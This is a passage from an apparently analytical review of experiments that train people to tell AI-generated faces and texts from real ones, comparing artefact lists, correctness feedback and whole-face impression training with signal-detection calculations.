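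Gray and colleagues predicted that training would help super-recognisers less than other people if super-recognisers were already good at spotting artefacts. It helped them at least as much, so the researchers conclude that super-recognisers normally use other cues. That may be true, but the argument is indirect. Untrained super-recognisers had a d′ of almost zero, so they had plenty to learn about artefacts whatever cues they had been using.

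### The ceiling on a list of errors

Simple arithmetic shows why lists of errors tend to produce such small gains. Suppose that a share p of generated faces shows an unmistakable error that never appears in a photograph. A trained judge catches all of these and guesses on every other face. The hit rate is then p + (1 − p)/2, since the judge also guesses right on half of the remaining fakes. Half of the photographs are right by luck too, so accuracy on a balanced test is

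½ × [p + (1 − p)/2] + ½ × ½ = ½ + p/4

If 20% of generated faces show the error, the judge scores 55%. Even if all of them did, the judge would score only 75%, because a judge using this method still guesses on every real photograph.

A judge does better by answering "real" whenever no error is visible. On a balanced test, the judge then catches a share p of the fakes and gets every photograph right, for an accuracy of ½ + p/2. If p is 20%, accuracy is 60%, the highest that anyone can reach using the list alone.

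Actual signs are less reliable than this because judges sometimes see them in photographs too. If judges see a sign in a share q of photographs, the better method gives ½ + (p − q)/2. Adding signs to the list increases both shares. Suppose a judge knows ten unrelated signs and sees each one in 5% of generated faces and 2% of photographs. The judge will see at least one sign in about 40% of the generated faces and 18% of the photographs, and will score 61%.

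The share p is also likely to fall over time. Developers have good reason to remove errors that people notice, and Gray and colleagues expect training effects to shrink as artefacts become less obvious. They point to two studies of morphed passport photographs, which blend the faces of different people. Training improved detection in the study whose images still had blurred hair and jawlines. It had no effect in the other, where the researchers had removed those artefacts and taught subtler signs such as smooth skin.

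People who use the generators can also lower p by discarding flawed images. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* compared hand-picked images with others made from the same prompts. Hand-picking lowered people's accuracy by about 8 points for Midjourney, 19 for Adobe Firefly and 17 for Stable Diffusion. Bray and colleagues note that someone could also edit out mismatched earrings or glasses, or avoid faces that have them. They add that checking every face would slow down anyone trying to create thousands of fake accounts, so faces with errors will still circulate. However, their participants saw faces 720 pixels across, and an earring is much harder to examine in a 110-pixel profile picture.

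Looking for known errors is the better method, but it misleads judges when someone has carefully selected fakes without those errors. A judge who takes their absence as evidence that a photograph is real will accept every such fake. On a balanced test of real photographs and these fakes, the judge will score 50%, the same as by guessing, but will believe they have checked each face properly.

Judges can also learn the wrong thing from a list of signs. *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* describes a lesson in which people learned that odd proportions might be a sign of a generated face, although Miller and colleagues had found that StyleGAN2 faces looked better proportioned than photographed ones. Odd proportions may still give away a badly made face, but a judge who infers that well-proportioned faces are real will make the same mistake that produced hyperrealism.

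### Why a short lesson may still be worth giving

Despite these limits, even a gain of four or five points may be worth having, because instruction costs so little. Clark and colleagues paid their judges nothing extra for the time they spent on the instructions, and only 50 cents more per person for the examples. Hints like those of Geissler and colleagues are short enough to fit in a social media post.

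Instruction can also help people without giving them any real skill. In the study by Gray and colleagues, typical judges without training were wrong more often than right, and five minutes of training raised accuracy most of the way to chance. A lesson can correct the idea that a machine could never write about love or use a semicolon, a belief that leads people to trust text for bad reasons.

Lessons may make people surer than they should be, though. After the examples lesson, Clark and colleagues' judges marked 65% of their answers "definitely", up from 50%, although their accuracy had risen by only five points. Judges in all four of Bray and colleagues' groups were fairly confident, at around 7 on a nine-point scale, and the more confident people were no more accurate than the rest. In Geissler and colleagues' experiment, the group that practised with feedback gained nothing in accuracy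 but reported the highest confidence, 74 out of 100 compared with 68 for untrained people, though this difference could have been chance. Someone who has improved only from below chance to chance would do best to ignore how a picture looks and check where it came from, but may be less inclined to check after learning a list of signs.

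## Correcting each judgement of a text

Correctness feedback avoids one weakness of cue instruction, which is that someone must decide in advance which signs are worth teaching. The fullest test of such feedback on text is a Czech experiment by Milička, Marklová and colleagues, published in its final form as *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* (2025). They knew of only one earlier test, in which Jakesch and colleagues found no benefit.

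### Seventeen pairs of Czech texts

The 254 judges were native Czech speakers with an average age of 24, and nearly all had a degree. Most came from a pool of volunteers for language experiments or were students earning course credit. The researchers left out another 33 people who failed a question that checked whether they were reading.

For each pair, judges chose the text they found easier to read, then the one they thought a person had written, and rated their confidence in that second answer from 1 to 7. One group got feedback after every pair, and the other got none until the end.

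| | No feedback until the end | Feedback after each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 55.4% | 65.1% |
| Range of plausible values (95%) | 52.0–58.7% | 62.4–67.8% |
| Change in odds of a correct answer with each further pair | −1% (could be chance) | +5% |
| Change in odds of a correct answer with each extra point of confidence | −13% | +9% (could be chance) |
| Odds of a correct answer when the human text seemed easier to read, compared with when the machine text did | 7.9 times | 3.4 times |

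(The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.)

If the rise of 5% per pair was steady, a group that averaged 65% would have started at about 55% and finished at about 74%. The starting figure matches the average of the judges without feedback, as expected, since neither group had learned anything yet. The actual results varied from pair to pair, but the feedback group stayed ahead throughout the second half of the session.

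Every pair contained one text of each kind, so a growing tendency to call texts machine-generated cannot explain the gain. Judges without feedback had a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.19, and those with feedback about 0.55. A teacher usually judges a single essay, and in that case a d′ of 0.55 would give only about 61% correct, even for someone with no bias towards either answer.

### Taking the easier text for the human one

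Judges in both groups found the machine's text easier to read in about 70% of pairs, yet they tended to think a person had written the easier text. A judge who always picked the harder text as the human one would have scored about 70%, more than the feedback group averaged.

Feedback weakened this mistake. By a rough calculation from the published odds, practically all of the improvement came from pairs in which the machine text seemed easier, so the false belief led to the wrong answer. On those pairs, the group without feedback got about 43% right and the feedback group about 58%. When the human text seemed easier, both groups did well, with about 85% correct without feedback and 82% with it.

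By the same calculation, judges without feedback named the easier text as the human one about 66% of the time, and judges with feedback about 54% of the time. The feedback group nearly ignored readability but, on average, had not learned to pick the harder text as the human one. These figures cover the whole session, so some judges may have reversed the rule by the end. Ignoring readability would by itself have raised accuracy by between four and five points. Accuracy rose by nearly ten, so the judges probably learned to use something else as well.

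Milička and colleagues tested whether differences in style between the two texts in a pair affected the judges' accuracy. They scored each text on eight scales, built from 121 features of Czech. Judges who received no feedback did better when the machine's text was more static than the human one (more nouns, fewer verbs), sounded more prepared, was more tightly connected or covered more topics. The researchers infer that people expect a machine to write in the style of an official report, which misleads them when it doesn't. In the feedback group, none of these four differences had a reliable effect, and the researchers conclude that feedback taught people to rely less on this expectation.

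The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about readability. An effect can be reliable in one group and unreliable in the other without differing much between them. On the scale from spontaneous to prepared, for example, the two groups' estimates were almost the same (−0.33 without feedback and −0.28 with it). All four effects were smaller in the feedback group, so the conclusion may well be right, but chance could easily have produced each gap between the groups.

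### The surest answers were the worst

Feedback did not change people's average confidence, which was 4.2 out of 7 with feedback and 4.3 without, but it did change which answers they were confident about. Without feedback, people were less accurate when they were more confident, and they were right less than half the time when they gave the highest confidence rating. With feedback, answers given the highest rating were much more accurate.

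Misread cues would produce this pattern. People tend to be most confident when a cue is strong, so a judge who reads a cue backwards will make the most confident mistakes on the pairs where it is clearest. The most confident judges of StyleGAN2 faces also made the most mistakes.

Milička and colleagues say that feedback helped judges match their confidence to their accuracy. The comparison between the groups supports this, since their trends differ by more than chance would readily produce. But within the feedback group, the tendency for accuracy to rise with confidence was not statistically reliable once the researchers had allowed for readability, style and the other variables in their model. It's therefore safer to conclude only that feedback stopped higher confidence from going with lower accuracy. Even this could be useful to teachers, who are most likely to accuse a student when they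 feel certain.

The study had one short session, and judges in the feedback group received feedback throughout, so it did not test how well they would do without it, immediately afterwards or weeks later. All the machine texts came from one version of GPT-4o, with one standard instruction and a setting that makes the model choose the most likely next word every time. Judges may therefore have learned patterns specific to that model and setting. Age and education made no reliable difference to accuracy, but a sample of young graduates was unlikely to show one.

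### Why feedback on short profiles failed

In the earlier experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people who received immediate feedback while judging freelancers' profiles were right 51.2% of the time. Unlike in the Czech experiment, they saw one text at a time, and the texts were in English and came from an older model. The researchers gave little detail about the form of the feedback. But the most useful difference may be how much people could learn about their mistakes from the feedback.

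In the Czech experiment, the readability rule applies to almost every pair, because one text usually reads more easily than the other. A judge who follows it will be wrong on about 12 of the 17 pairs and will soon have reason to doubt it. In the profiles, the false rules applied less often and failed less clearly. Readers saw grammatical problems in 14.8% of the machine-written profiles and 19.6% of the human ones. A judge who takes such problems as the sign of a machine will therefore misjudge about 57% of the profiles that have them. But only about two profiles in a set of twelve will have them, which is too few to show that the rule is wrong slightly more often than right.

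People also had less to gain from feedback on those profiles. The cues they read correctly could have given them 58.8% accuracy, while picking the harder text in the Czech pairs would have given about 70%. The failure with profiles therefore suggests that a dozen answers are too few when the cues are weak or rare, but it doesn't show that feedback on text is useless.

Another result, from teachers of English as a second language, falls between the two. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024), a survey of detection methods, cites a study in which these teachers identified machine-written essays with 61% accuracy, and with 67% after a little exposure to such essays and some self-training. The gain is about what one might expect from the Czech results, but exposure and self-training are both less structured than correction after each answer, and the reported gain reflects both together.

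### Longer practice with Real or Fake Text

Few judges in these experiments saw more than twenty texts or pairs. The players of Real or Fake Text, the game in which a passage switches from human to machine writing, practised for much longer. Dugan and colleagues recruited 241 players from two sections of a university course on artificial intelligence and analysed 21,646 rounds, about 90 per player. Each student played the first 50 rounds in one assigned genre (news, stories, recipes or presidential speeches) and could then choose the genre.

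Students in one section received a fixed two points of course credit for playing for half an hour. Students in the other received one point of credit for every 250 game points, up to two, so full credit would take about 235 rounds at that section's average score.

| | Fixed credit, basic instructions | Credit for score, detailed guide |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 141 | 102 |
| Average rounds per player | 46 | 148 |
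| Average points per round | 1.97 | 2.13 |
| Correlation between rounds played and score | −0.06 | 0.42 |

Only the second section improved with practice. Its guide to machine errors, its incentive, or the amount of practice could explain this. Its students played about three times as many rounds, and if improvement takes a hundred rounds, students who stopped after 46 could not have shown it.

The correlation of 0.42 may also overstate how much individual students learned. If weaker players gave up sooner, better players would make up more of the later rounds, and the average score would rise even if nobody improved. Dugan and colleagues did find that people who played more rounds tended to score higher.

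Another problem is that the scoring rule rewards waiting. The researchers removed any run of five or more identical guesses, which affected 61 of the 241 players, but a student who had learned to guess late while varying the exact sentence would have passed this filter. Students whose credit depended on points had the most reason to do this. It is somewhat reassuring that players with higher average scores also found the exact boundary more often (a correlation of 0.88), but this comparison between players does not show that individual students found it more often as they practised.

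Motivation probably also matters because it makes players pay more attention. As a check, the researchers included rounds in which a news article continued with sentences from a different article. They expected these rounds to be trivial, but players averaged only 2.75 points out of five. Many of the points lost in this game must therefore come from hurried or careless play and not from an inability to recognise machine text. Players who took longer scored higher. The students earning credit for points spent 6.4 seconds on each sentence, compared with 5.7 for the others, so the credit may have increased their attention as well as their learning.

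Players could also choose a reason for each guess. Those who said that a sentence broke common sense, was irrelevant or contradicted earlier sentences averaged about 2.5 points, while those who chose grammar averaged 1.8, the lowest of any reason. Recipes were slightly easier than stories or news, perhaps because each began with a list of ingredients. If a later step used cream and the list had none, a player could easily spot and explain the contradiction.

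These results mostly concern GPT-2, which made many such errors. The researchers tried GPT-3 in a second round and found no reliable difference in scores, but they thought the game might not separate stronger models well because players see only one sentence at a time. The students were also taking an advanced course in artificial intelligence, so they are unusual even among students.

### False beliefs or a new skill

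Feedback on text might correct people's beliefs or train a skill. On the belief account, people start with a few false ideas, such as that machines write stiffly or that easy-to-read prose comes from humans, and drop them after a run of wrong answers. They should improve quickly and then level off, and be able to say what they changed their minds about. On the skill account, they slowly become sensitive to differences they can't describe, as someone might learn to tell identical twins apart without knowing how. They should then keep improving for as long as there is more to notice.

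Much of the Czech evidence fits the belief account. The judges improved within 17 pairs, which is very little practice for a new perceptual skill. The improvement came from pairs in which a common false belief would have misled them. Several judges without feedback were consistently wrong, but none in the feedback group were. People can't be consistently wrong by guessing, so these judges must have been following a rule that failed, and feedback probably led similar judges who got it to abandon the rule early.

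Ceasing to rely on readability would account for less than half of people's improvement. The rest could come from correcting other false beliefs, including those about stiff style, or from noticing something new. The only feature that reliably helped the feedback group and not the other was the machine's shift towards general statements and away from particular people and things. The judges may have really discovered this cue, but the result may equally be luck, since the researchers tested about thirty variables in that group and it only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

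The longer improvement in Real or Fake Text looks more like the slow growth of a skill, if the students really did get better at detection. They also got faster as they played, as people often do when a skill becomes automatic, although bored players speed up too. The reasons they gave fit this account less well. Players who named a contradiction did much better than those who named bad grammar, which would be unexpected if players had relied mainly on differences they couldn't describe. The guide had also taught many of them what to look for, so they didn't have to discover these reasons from feedback.

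The average learning curve cannot show whether judges drop a false belief suddenly or acquire a skill slowly. If each judge's accuracy jumped from 55% to 75% on dropping a false belief, but different judges did this at different points in the session, the group average would still rise smoothly. The jumps would be visible only in individual records, and 17 answers per judge are far too few to detect them. A judge with a constant 65% chance of being right will often get anywhere from 9 to 13 pairs right by luck alone.

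A useful experiment would therefore give each judge several hundred pairs, spread over several days because people tire. In *Can Humans Tell?*, accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 judgements and fell after about 30. This is only a rough guide to how long people can concentrate, since participants made about two judgements each on average and very few can have reached 30. If scores levelled off after 20 or 30 pairs even when judges were rested, that would favour the belief account, whereas scores still rising after 300 pairs would favour the skill account.

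Researchers could also run a simpler test by telling new judges, in one sentence, that the text that reads more easily is usually the machine's, without giving them any feedback. On the belief account, these judges should do about as well as people who learned from feedback, and perhaps better, since following this rule exactly would give about 70% on the Czech pairs. If trained judges still did better after hundreds of pairs, they would have to know something beyond the rule. Pairs in which both texts read equally easily would help show how much that knowledge helps, because the rule can't be used on them.

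Researchers could also ask trained judges to write down their rules, then have newcomers apply them to new texts. If the newcomers did as well as the trained judges, that would suggest people can put this knowledge into words. If they did much worse, the trained judges would be using something they hadn't managed to describe.

Asking for reasons is not enough because, as Jakesch and colleagues point out, people may not know what guided them. In *TURING*, Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues ran a test on 500 texts in ten genres and let 214 people choose descriptions to justify their answers. Accuracy was about 59%, and the descriptions had very little effect on it. The reasons given in Real or Fake Text were more informative, perhaps because players attached each one to a particular sentence, which left less room to invent an explanation afterwards.

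## Correcting judgements of faces and training overall impressions

In an early large experiment, telling people after each face whether they were right seems to have taught them very little. Such feedback ought to have helped. It helped the Czech judges because one false belief misled them on most pairs, and people hold similar false beliefs about generated faces.

### Feedback on 128 faces

That experiment dates from 2022 and used StyleGAN2, which is now outdated. Nightingale and Farid collected 400 generated faces and 400 photographs matched to them in age, gender, race and general appearance. They first showed 128 of these faces, one at a time, to each of 315 people, who were right 48.2% of the time. According to *Synthetic faces* (2021), by Nightingale, Agarwal and colleagues, the participants had seen a short tutorial with examples of both kinds of face. They had no lesson on artefacts.

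A new group of 219 people took a tutorial on common artefacts and were then told after each answer whether it was right. They averaged 59.0% correct, with a d′ of 0.46. Learning from the feedback should have made them more accurate on later faces, but they scored 59.3% in the first half of the test and 58.8% in the second. Nightingale and Farid call the effect of the feedback limited, and most of the gain of nearly eleven points probably came from the tutorial.

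This isn't certain, because people may have learned something from the first few corrections and then stopped, which an average over half the test would hide. Tiredness may also have cancelled out some slow learning.

A list of errors could produce a gain of this size. A judge who answers "real" unless they see an error will score 59% if the share of faces with visible errors is 18 percentage points higher among the generated faces than among the photographs. Chen, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces*, describe these StyleGAN2 images as free of obvious artefacts, so the trainees must have been looking for small ones.

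More than a hundred corrections may have added so little because hyperrealism appeared only for the White faces, and the pool had equal numbers of White, Black, East Asian and South Asian faces. A belief such as "well-proportioned faces are real" may therefore have failed clearly on only about a quarter of the test. The tutorial may also have made the corrections less effective. Someone who has just learned to look for errors and then gets a face wrong will probably conclude that they missed an error, rather than question their general impression of the face.

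Chen and colleagues tried teaching people to pick up the differences between real and generated faces from labelled examples, without telling them what the differences were. They had 237 people judge 32 faces in each of three rounds, with training before the second and third. One group learned about three artefacts (odd accessories, blotchy skin and strange backgrounds). A second group pressed a button to see three photographs of real people, then another to see a generated face of the same gender and race, and did this eight times per session. A third group had both lessons. All three groups got better at detecting generated faces, which suggests that labelled comparisons can teach people something without a list of signs. But the study had no untrained group, so practice at the task may explain part of the improvement.

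### Rating the whole face

Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, also used labelled faces and gave no list of errors, but they told trainees which qualities to think about. In the hyperrealism study, which Dawel had worked on, people could perceive the relevant qualities of a face but often drew the wrong conclusion from them. *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which untrained super-recognisers scored 57.3% and other people 50.7%, apparently because super-recognisers respond to how unusually average the generated faces look. Dawel and her colleagues wondered whether other people could learn to do the same.

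Forty-five people came to a laboratory at the Australian National University and saw about 100 faces, the generated ones made with StyleGAN3. Eric Mah, who helped to lead a replication in Canada, describes the procedure in The Martlet's *New study contributed to by UVic Different Minds Lab successfully trains humans*. Trainees saw each face labelled as human or AI, then rated it on six qualities: distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. Mah says the training took about thirty minutes, while *People can learn to spot AI faces*, an article for the general public by Dawel, Mah and colleagues, mentions an hour or so of practice.

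Nobody told the trainees how any of the six qualities related to whether a face was real or AI-generated. They had to notice for themselves that, for example, faces labelled as AI kept getting high ratings for symmetry and low ones for memorability. Clare Sutherland, another of the researchers, describes this a little more loosely in the University of Aberdeen's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud*, saying the team "just alert people to some of the key differences". The trainees also made no guess before they saw the label, so the rating exercise gave them no feedback on whether they were right. It trained them through labelled examples and guided attention.

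The researchers tested everyone before and after the training, using faces that had not appeared in it. In one test, people had to pick out a generated face shown alongside two photographs. Average accuracy rose from 40% to 80%.

Guessing on this test gives 33%, so "doubling" partly reflects the format. On pairs, someone who starts at 50% could double their score only by getting every answer right. If the impressions from both kinds of face follow equally wide bell curves, as assumed before, 40% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.23 and 80% to about 1.65. A judge with those sensitivities and no leaning towards either answer would go from about 55% to about 80% on single faces, and from 56% to 88% on pairs. This may explain why MacLaurin's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud* reports a smaller improvement of nearly 30 per cent, which could come from another test in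 the same study.

By either figure, this effect is much larger than training on artefacts has produced. After a five-minute lesson, the super-recognisers whom Gray and colleagues tested on StyleGAN3 faces had a d′ of 0.74, while typical judges still had a d′ of about zero. The comparison is rough because the lessons differed greatly in length and the researchers chose their images separately.

All 45 trainees improved, and several came close to 100%. If the training had done nothing, each person would have been about as likely to get worse as to get better, so 45 improvements would have been about as unlikely as 45 heads in a row. Practice is harder to rule out than chance, but Dawel and colleagues report that it cannot account for the gain, based on a separate control study in which people took the test twice. In the Canadian replication, people trained online and the results were as strong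 as the original ones, so the gain did not depend on one laboratory or on having a trainer in the room.

Before the training, people's confidence did not properly reflect how accurate they were, and afterwards it did. Dawel and colleagues add that trainees became faster and more confident when they were right. Gray and colleagues' trainees, by contrast, took nearly twice as long over each face as untrained people. Looking for a bad tooth or a blurred hairline takes time, while people form a general impression of a face almost at once, so the greater speed suggests that Dawel and colleagues' trainees relied on general impressions. It also makes it less likely that they did better just by trying harder.

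### Telling people which impressions to trust

A team at the University of Southampton started from the same findings about hyperrealism but did tell people what each quality meant. *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* describes their programme, DISCERN-AI, and the four experiments that tested it, with 661 people in total. The researchers preregistered all four, recording their plans before they collected the data. The faces came from StyleGAN2.

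The full session lasts 15 to 20 minutes, according to the University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026). Trainees first learn about qualities that mislead people. A well-proportioned or familiar-looking face is more likely to be generated, and a memorable one is more likely to be real. They then learn useful signs that people tend to overlook, such as a polished, high-quality image (more likely to be generated) or a distinctive, quirky one (more likely to be real). Finally, they learn to disregard features that seem suspicious but help very little, including smooth skin and smiling.

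Smiling is an unhelpful feature for telling real faces from generated ones. Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces* reports that 65.5% of the photographs in Nightingale and Farid's collection showed a smile, compared with 58.8% of the generated faces. On a test with equal numbers of each, a judge who called every smiling face generated and every other face real would score about 47%, and one who did the reverse would score about 53%.

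Besides instruction, the University of Southampton's plan for the project included blocks of practice, each devoted to one feature. Trainees would read how to use the feature, see faces that showed it strongly, guess whether each face was real or generated, and then learn the right answer. Real and generated faces would appear in a mixed order, because earlier research on learning had found that mixing categories helps people tell them apart. Members of the team had already used this kind of practice to train people to tell true news headlines from false ones.

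The table sets the contents of both programmes beside what Miller and colleagues found out about StyleGAN2 faces and untrained judges.

| Quality | Generated faces compared with photographs | How untrained judges used it | Rated in Dawel and colleagues' training | Place in DISCERN-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good proportions | More | Backwards | Yes | Misleading |
| Memorability | Less | Backwards | Yes | Misleading |
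| Familiarity | More | Backwards | No | Misleading |
| Distinctiveness | Less | Ignored | Yes | Overlooked |
| Image quality | Higher | Ignored | No | Overlooked |
| Expressiveness | Less | Ignored | Yes | – |
| Symmetry | More | Correctly | Yes | – |
| Attractiveness | More | Correctly | Yes | – |
| Smooth skin, smiling | Little or no difference | As suspicious | No | Irrelevant |

(A dash means that the university's description of the programme does not list the quality.)

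In a news release from the Australian National University, Dawel says that untrained people often take symmetry, good proportions and attractiveness as signs that a face is human. The earlier experiment supports this for proportions but not for attractiveness, which judges used correctly. The evidence on symmetry is less clear, because the British Psychological Society's *AI faces seem realer than real* lists it among the features that people failed to use. Judges needed to reverse how they interpreted only some of the six qualities, and just needed to give others more weight.

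In the first DISCERN-AI experiment, people took a test, completed the training and took another test. Practice could explain an improvement between the two tests, so in the second experiment some people did the training and others did a control task (Tetris, according to the project plan) before both groups were tested. The last two experiments used a shortened version of the training, with one test straight afterwards and another 20 days later. Across all four experiments, people scored below chance before the training or after the control task, and above chance after the training, including on the later test. The university also reports that hits rose and false alarms fell.

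However, moving from below chance to above chance does not take much skill, since a group that starts at 43% accuracy would reach 57% just by reversing every answer.

The university also says that computer models trained on the same cues outperformed the trainees, with 94% accuracy. The project plan attributes this figure to Miller and colleagues' 2023 program, so it is probably not a new finding. That program used averages over many raters, so 94% is also a poor standard for a single trainee.

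### Why whole-face qualities might train better than artefacts

The most obvious advantage of overall qualities is that every face has some degree of symmetry and distinctiveness, whereas only some generated faces have a mismatched earring. Fraudsters can also discard images with visible errors, much as Chen and colleagues did when they prepared their test. They generated 5,000 StyleGAN3 faces, of which 510 were rated high quality by at least two of the three people who checked them. Very distorted proportions were among the faults that ruled a face out. Selecting images this way removes the artefacts but may leave a more regular set of faces, which would make the overall impression a better sign of machine origin.

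Practice also helps more when trainees are learning to judge a quality that every face has, such as its proportions, because they can learn something from every labelled face. A lesson about earrings applies only to faces with earrings, and Bray and colleagues' trainees used their four most accurate signs in only about a quarter of their answers.

People can also combine several weak impressions. Suppose that six unrelated qualities each separate generated faces from photographs by half a standard deviation, so that a judge who used only one of them would score about 60%. If a judge gives all six equal weight, the result is

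d′ = 0.5 × (number of qualities read correctly − number read backwards) ÷ √6

A judge who reads two of the six cues correctly and four backwards has a d′ of −0.41 and scores 42%. If the judge learns to read all six correctly, d′ rises to 1.22 and the score to 73%. The judge's eyesight and perception of each face are unchanged, which may be why half an hour of training could be enough.

Real qualities overlap, so combining them will help less than this. Symmetrical faces tend to look well proportioned, for instance, so judging both symmetry and proportion adds little information. To reach the d′ of 1.65 implied by Dawel and colleagues' result, six unrelated qualities would each have to separate the faces by about 0.67 standard deviations, and overlapping qualities by more. That is possible, but the trainees may also have learned to use something besides the six qualities.

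Scientific American points out that artefacts can disappear with a software update or even a different prompt. Dawel and colleagues suggest that overall qualities may last longer, because they come from a bias built into the way generators learn. This is a reasonable prediction about generators that tend to produce typical faces, but neither programme has tested it by training people on one generator and testing them on a very different one.

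Neither programme compared its training with a lesson on artefacts. The case for training overall impressions rests on comparisons between separate studies, which differed in their faces, tests, participants and training times. A fair comparison would randomly assign people to half an hour of either kind of training and test everyone on the same images.

### Faces from one family of generators

The same developer made StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3 and trained both on the same collection of Flickr portraits. The signs that people learned in both programmes could therefore be specific to those generators or that collection.

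There is some evidence that the cues to a generated face differ between generators. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* used faces from the diffusion generator Adobe Firefly. People rated these faces as more distinctive than real ones, the opposite of the pattern with StyleGAN, so the images would mislead someone who had learned that distinctive faces are real. The judges also showed no hyperrealism, so they needed less correction.

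Even with StyleGAN, the lesson may work less well for faces from groups that were rarer in the model's training photographs. Generated faces from those groups may look less average, so a trainee who relies on averageness could miss more of them.

Newer generators also take written prompts, so a fraudster who knows about the training can request a crooked nose or an unusual expression as easily as discard a face with three earrings. Dawel and colleagues accept that the clues may change from one model to another. They suggest updating the training images but say they don't yet have evidence that this will work.

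### Which ingredient did the work

Both programmes combine several kinds of training, but comparing them with the earlier studies narrows down what matters.

| Training | Where it directed attention | Told trainees what the signs meant | Guess followed by correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightingale and Farid | Artefacts | Yes | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues, photographs and generated faces | Nothing in particular | No | No |
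| Dawel and colleagues | Six overall qualities | No | No |
| DISCERN-AI | Overall qualities and features to ignore | Yes | Yes |

Dawel and colleagues' trainees improved greatly without either of the last two ingredients, but Nightingale and Farid's trainees had both, and their accuracy did not rise during the test. The most likely explanation is that improvement depends heavily on what trainees are paying attention to when they find out whether a face is real or machine-generated. That feedback can only strengthen or weaken an idea the trainee has in mind, so someone examining earrings may never connect it with the overall look of the face.

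But perhaps the ratings were unnecessary, and 100 clearly labelled faces would have been enough. Sutherland says that the researchers gradually got a feel for which faces looked generated as they worked with the images. To test this, researchers could show three groups the same labelled faces for the same length of time. One group would make the six ratings, another would rate nothing, and the third would rate something irrelevant, such as how old each person looks. If all three did equally well, the improvement would be due to the labels.

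Trainees may also learn something other than what the researchers meant to teach. Chen and colleagues asked people what they had learned and found that they used artefacts the training had not covered. Dawel and colleagues' trainees could likewise have noticed something about skin texture or backgrounds in StyleGAN3 images. The test faces were new but came from the same generator, so they would have had the same peculiarities. A stricter test would use photographs and generated faces that other people had rated as equally symmetrical, memorable and so on. Trainees who relied on the six qualities would then drop to about chance.

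### The room that a misreading leaves

Faces that people misread are unusually well suited to training, because people already perceive the relevant signs and only have to learn to interpret them the opposite way. There are fewer mistakes to correct when people already read most signs correctly, as the judges of Sulimani and colleagues' greyscale faces may have done when they scored 65%.

This objection applies most directly to DISCERN-AI, whose trainees began below chance. It explains less of Dawel and colleagues' result, because their trainees began at 40% on a test where guessing gives 33%. Reversing all their preferences would have lowered their score. They could still have misread a good deal at the start, however, since correct and backwards readings can cancel out.

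Testing the training on newer images could show whether the method itself is good or the earlier images happened to suit it. People were right only 41% of the time about the retouched ChatGPT portraits in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, so they seem to be misreading something there too, though it may not be proportions or memorability. Researchers would first have to find out, as Miller and colleagues did for StyleGAN2, which impressions differ between these images and photographs, and whether people take each one as a sign that a face is real or generated.

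## Whether training improves discrimination or only raises suspicion

Training can raise the share of fakes that people catch without making them any better at telling fakes from photographs. Suppose a judge has a d′ (the measure of how well someone separates the two) of 1 and a criterion, c, of 0.3, which is a mild leaning towards "real". This judge catches 58% of fakes and wrongly calls 21% of photographs fake. If training only moves c to −0.3, an equally mild leaning towards "fake", the judge catches 79% of fakes but wrongly calls 42% of photographs fake. Accuracy on a test with equal numbers of fakes and photographs is 68% both before and after training.

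Lists of signs of machine generation seem especially likely to make people more suspicious, because they give only reasons to answer "fake". Someone who has just studied several badly drawn ears may find something odd about a real ear.

### Training against a coffee break

The results in *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* come close to those of this imaginary judge. Rehman, Meier and colleagues showed 184 adults 32 faces, one at a time, for up to 15 seconds each. Each half of the test had eight real faces and eight fakes, four from an online tool built on StyleGAN2 and four from one that uses diffusion. The researchers aligned and cropped all the images the same way so that framing would not give the fakes away. After 16 faces, 95 people took the training and the other 89 had a coffee break of up to five minutes.

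The trainees first learned to examine a face region by region, including the ears, eyes and hair. The researchers borrowed this method from a course that had made people better at matching photographs of strangers. Ears may help people match faces without helping them spot generated ones. The trainees then studied examples of five kinds of flaw, in skin texture, symmetry, facial features, accessories and background.

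Some of the descriptions would fit many real photographs. Trainees learned that generated skin may look too smooth or too textured, and that the two halves of a generated face may not match, although real faces are rarely quite symmetrical.

| | Trained group, before | Trained group, after | Control group, before | Control group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 57% | 79% | 58% | 58% |
| False-alarm rate | 22% | 37% | 21% | 22% |
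| Correct overall | 67.4% | 71.1% | 68.1% | 68.3% |
| d′ | 0.94 | 1.15 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| c | 0.30 | −0.24 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

(The values of d′ and c follow from each group's average rates. They only approximate what one would get by scoring each person separately.)

After the training, the two groups differed on both fake and real faces by far more than chance would produce. The gain in accuracy is less certain. The trained group improved reliably, by 3.7 points, but its 2.8-point lead over the control group afterwards could have been due to chance. Comparing the two groups' gains is fairer because the trained group started slightly behind. By a rough calculation from the published tests, the difference between their gains also falls short of the usual threshold for significance, though only just.

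Rehman and colleagues write that the trained group showed "increased sensitivity", but they mean that its members had become more inclined to call a face fake. Sensitivity in the technical sense, the ability to tell real faces from fake ones, rose by only about 0.2, while a bias towards answering "real" became a nearly equal bias towards answering "fake".

These averages combine very different results for the two generators. Before training, the trained group caught 89% of the diffusion faces but only 25% of the StyleGAN2 faces. They also called 22% of photographs fake, so they could hardly tell the StyleGAN2 faces from photographs (a d′ of about 0.10). Afterwards they caught 95% of the diffusion faces and 63% of the StyleGAN2 faces. The control group caught 24% of the StyleGAN2 faces in the second half, so those faces were no easier than the earlier ones.

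The extra false alarms give an estimate of how far the trainees' threshold moved. That shift alone would have led them to catch about 95% of the diffusion faces and 41% of the StyleGAN2 faces. Suspicion can therefore explain the whole change on diffusion faces, but only about 16 of the 38 points gained on StyleGAN2 faces. The trainees' d′ for StyleGAN2 faces rose to about 0.67, so they do seem to have become better at telling those faces from real ones.

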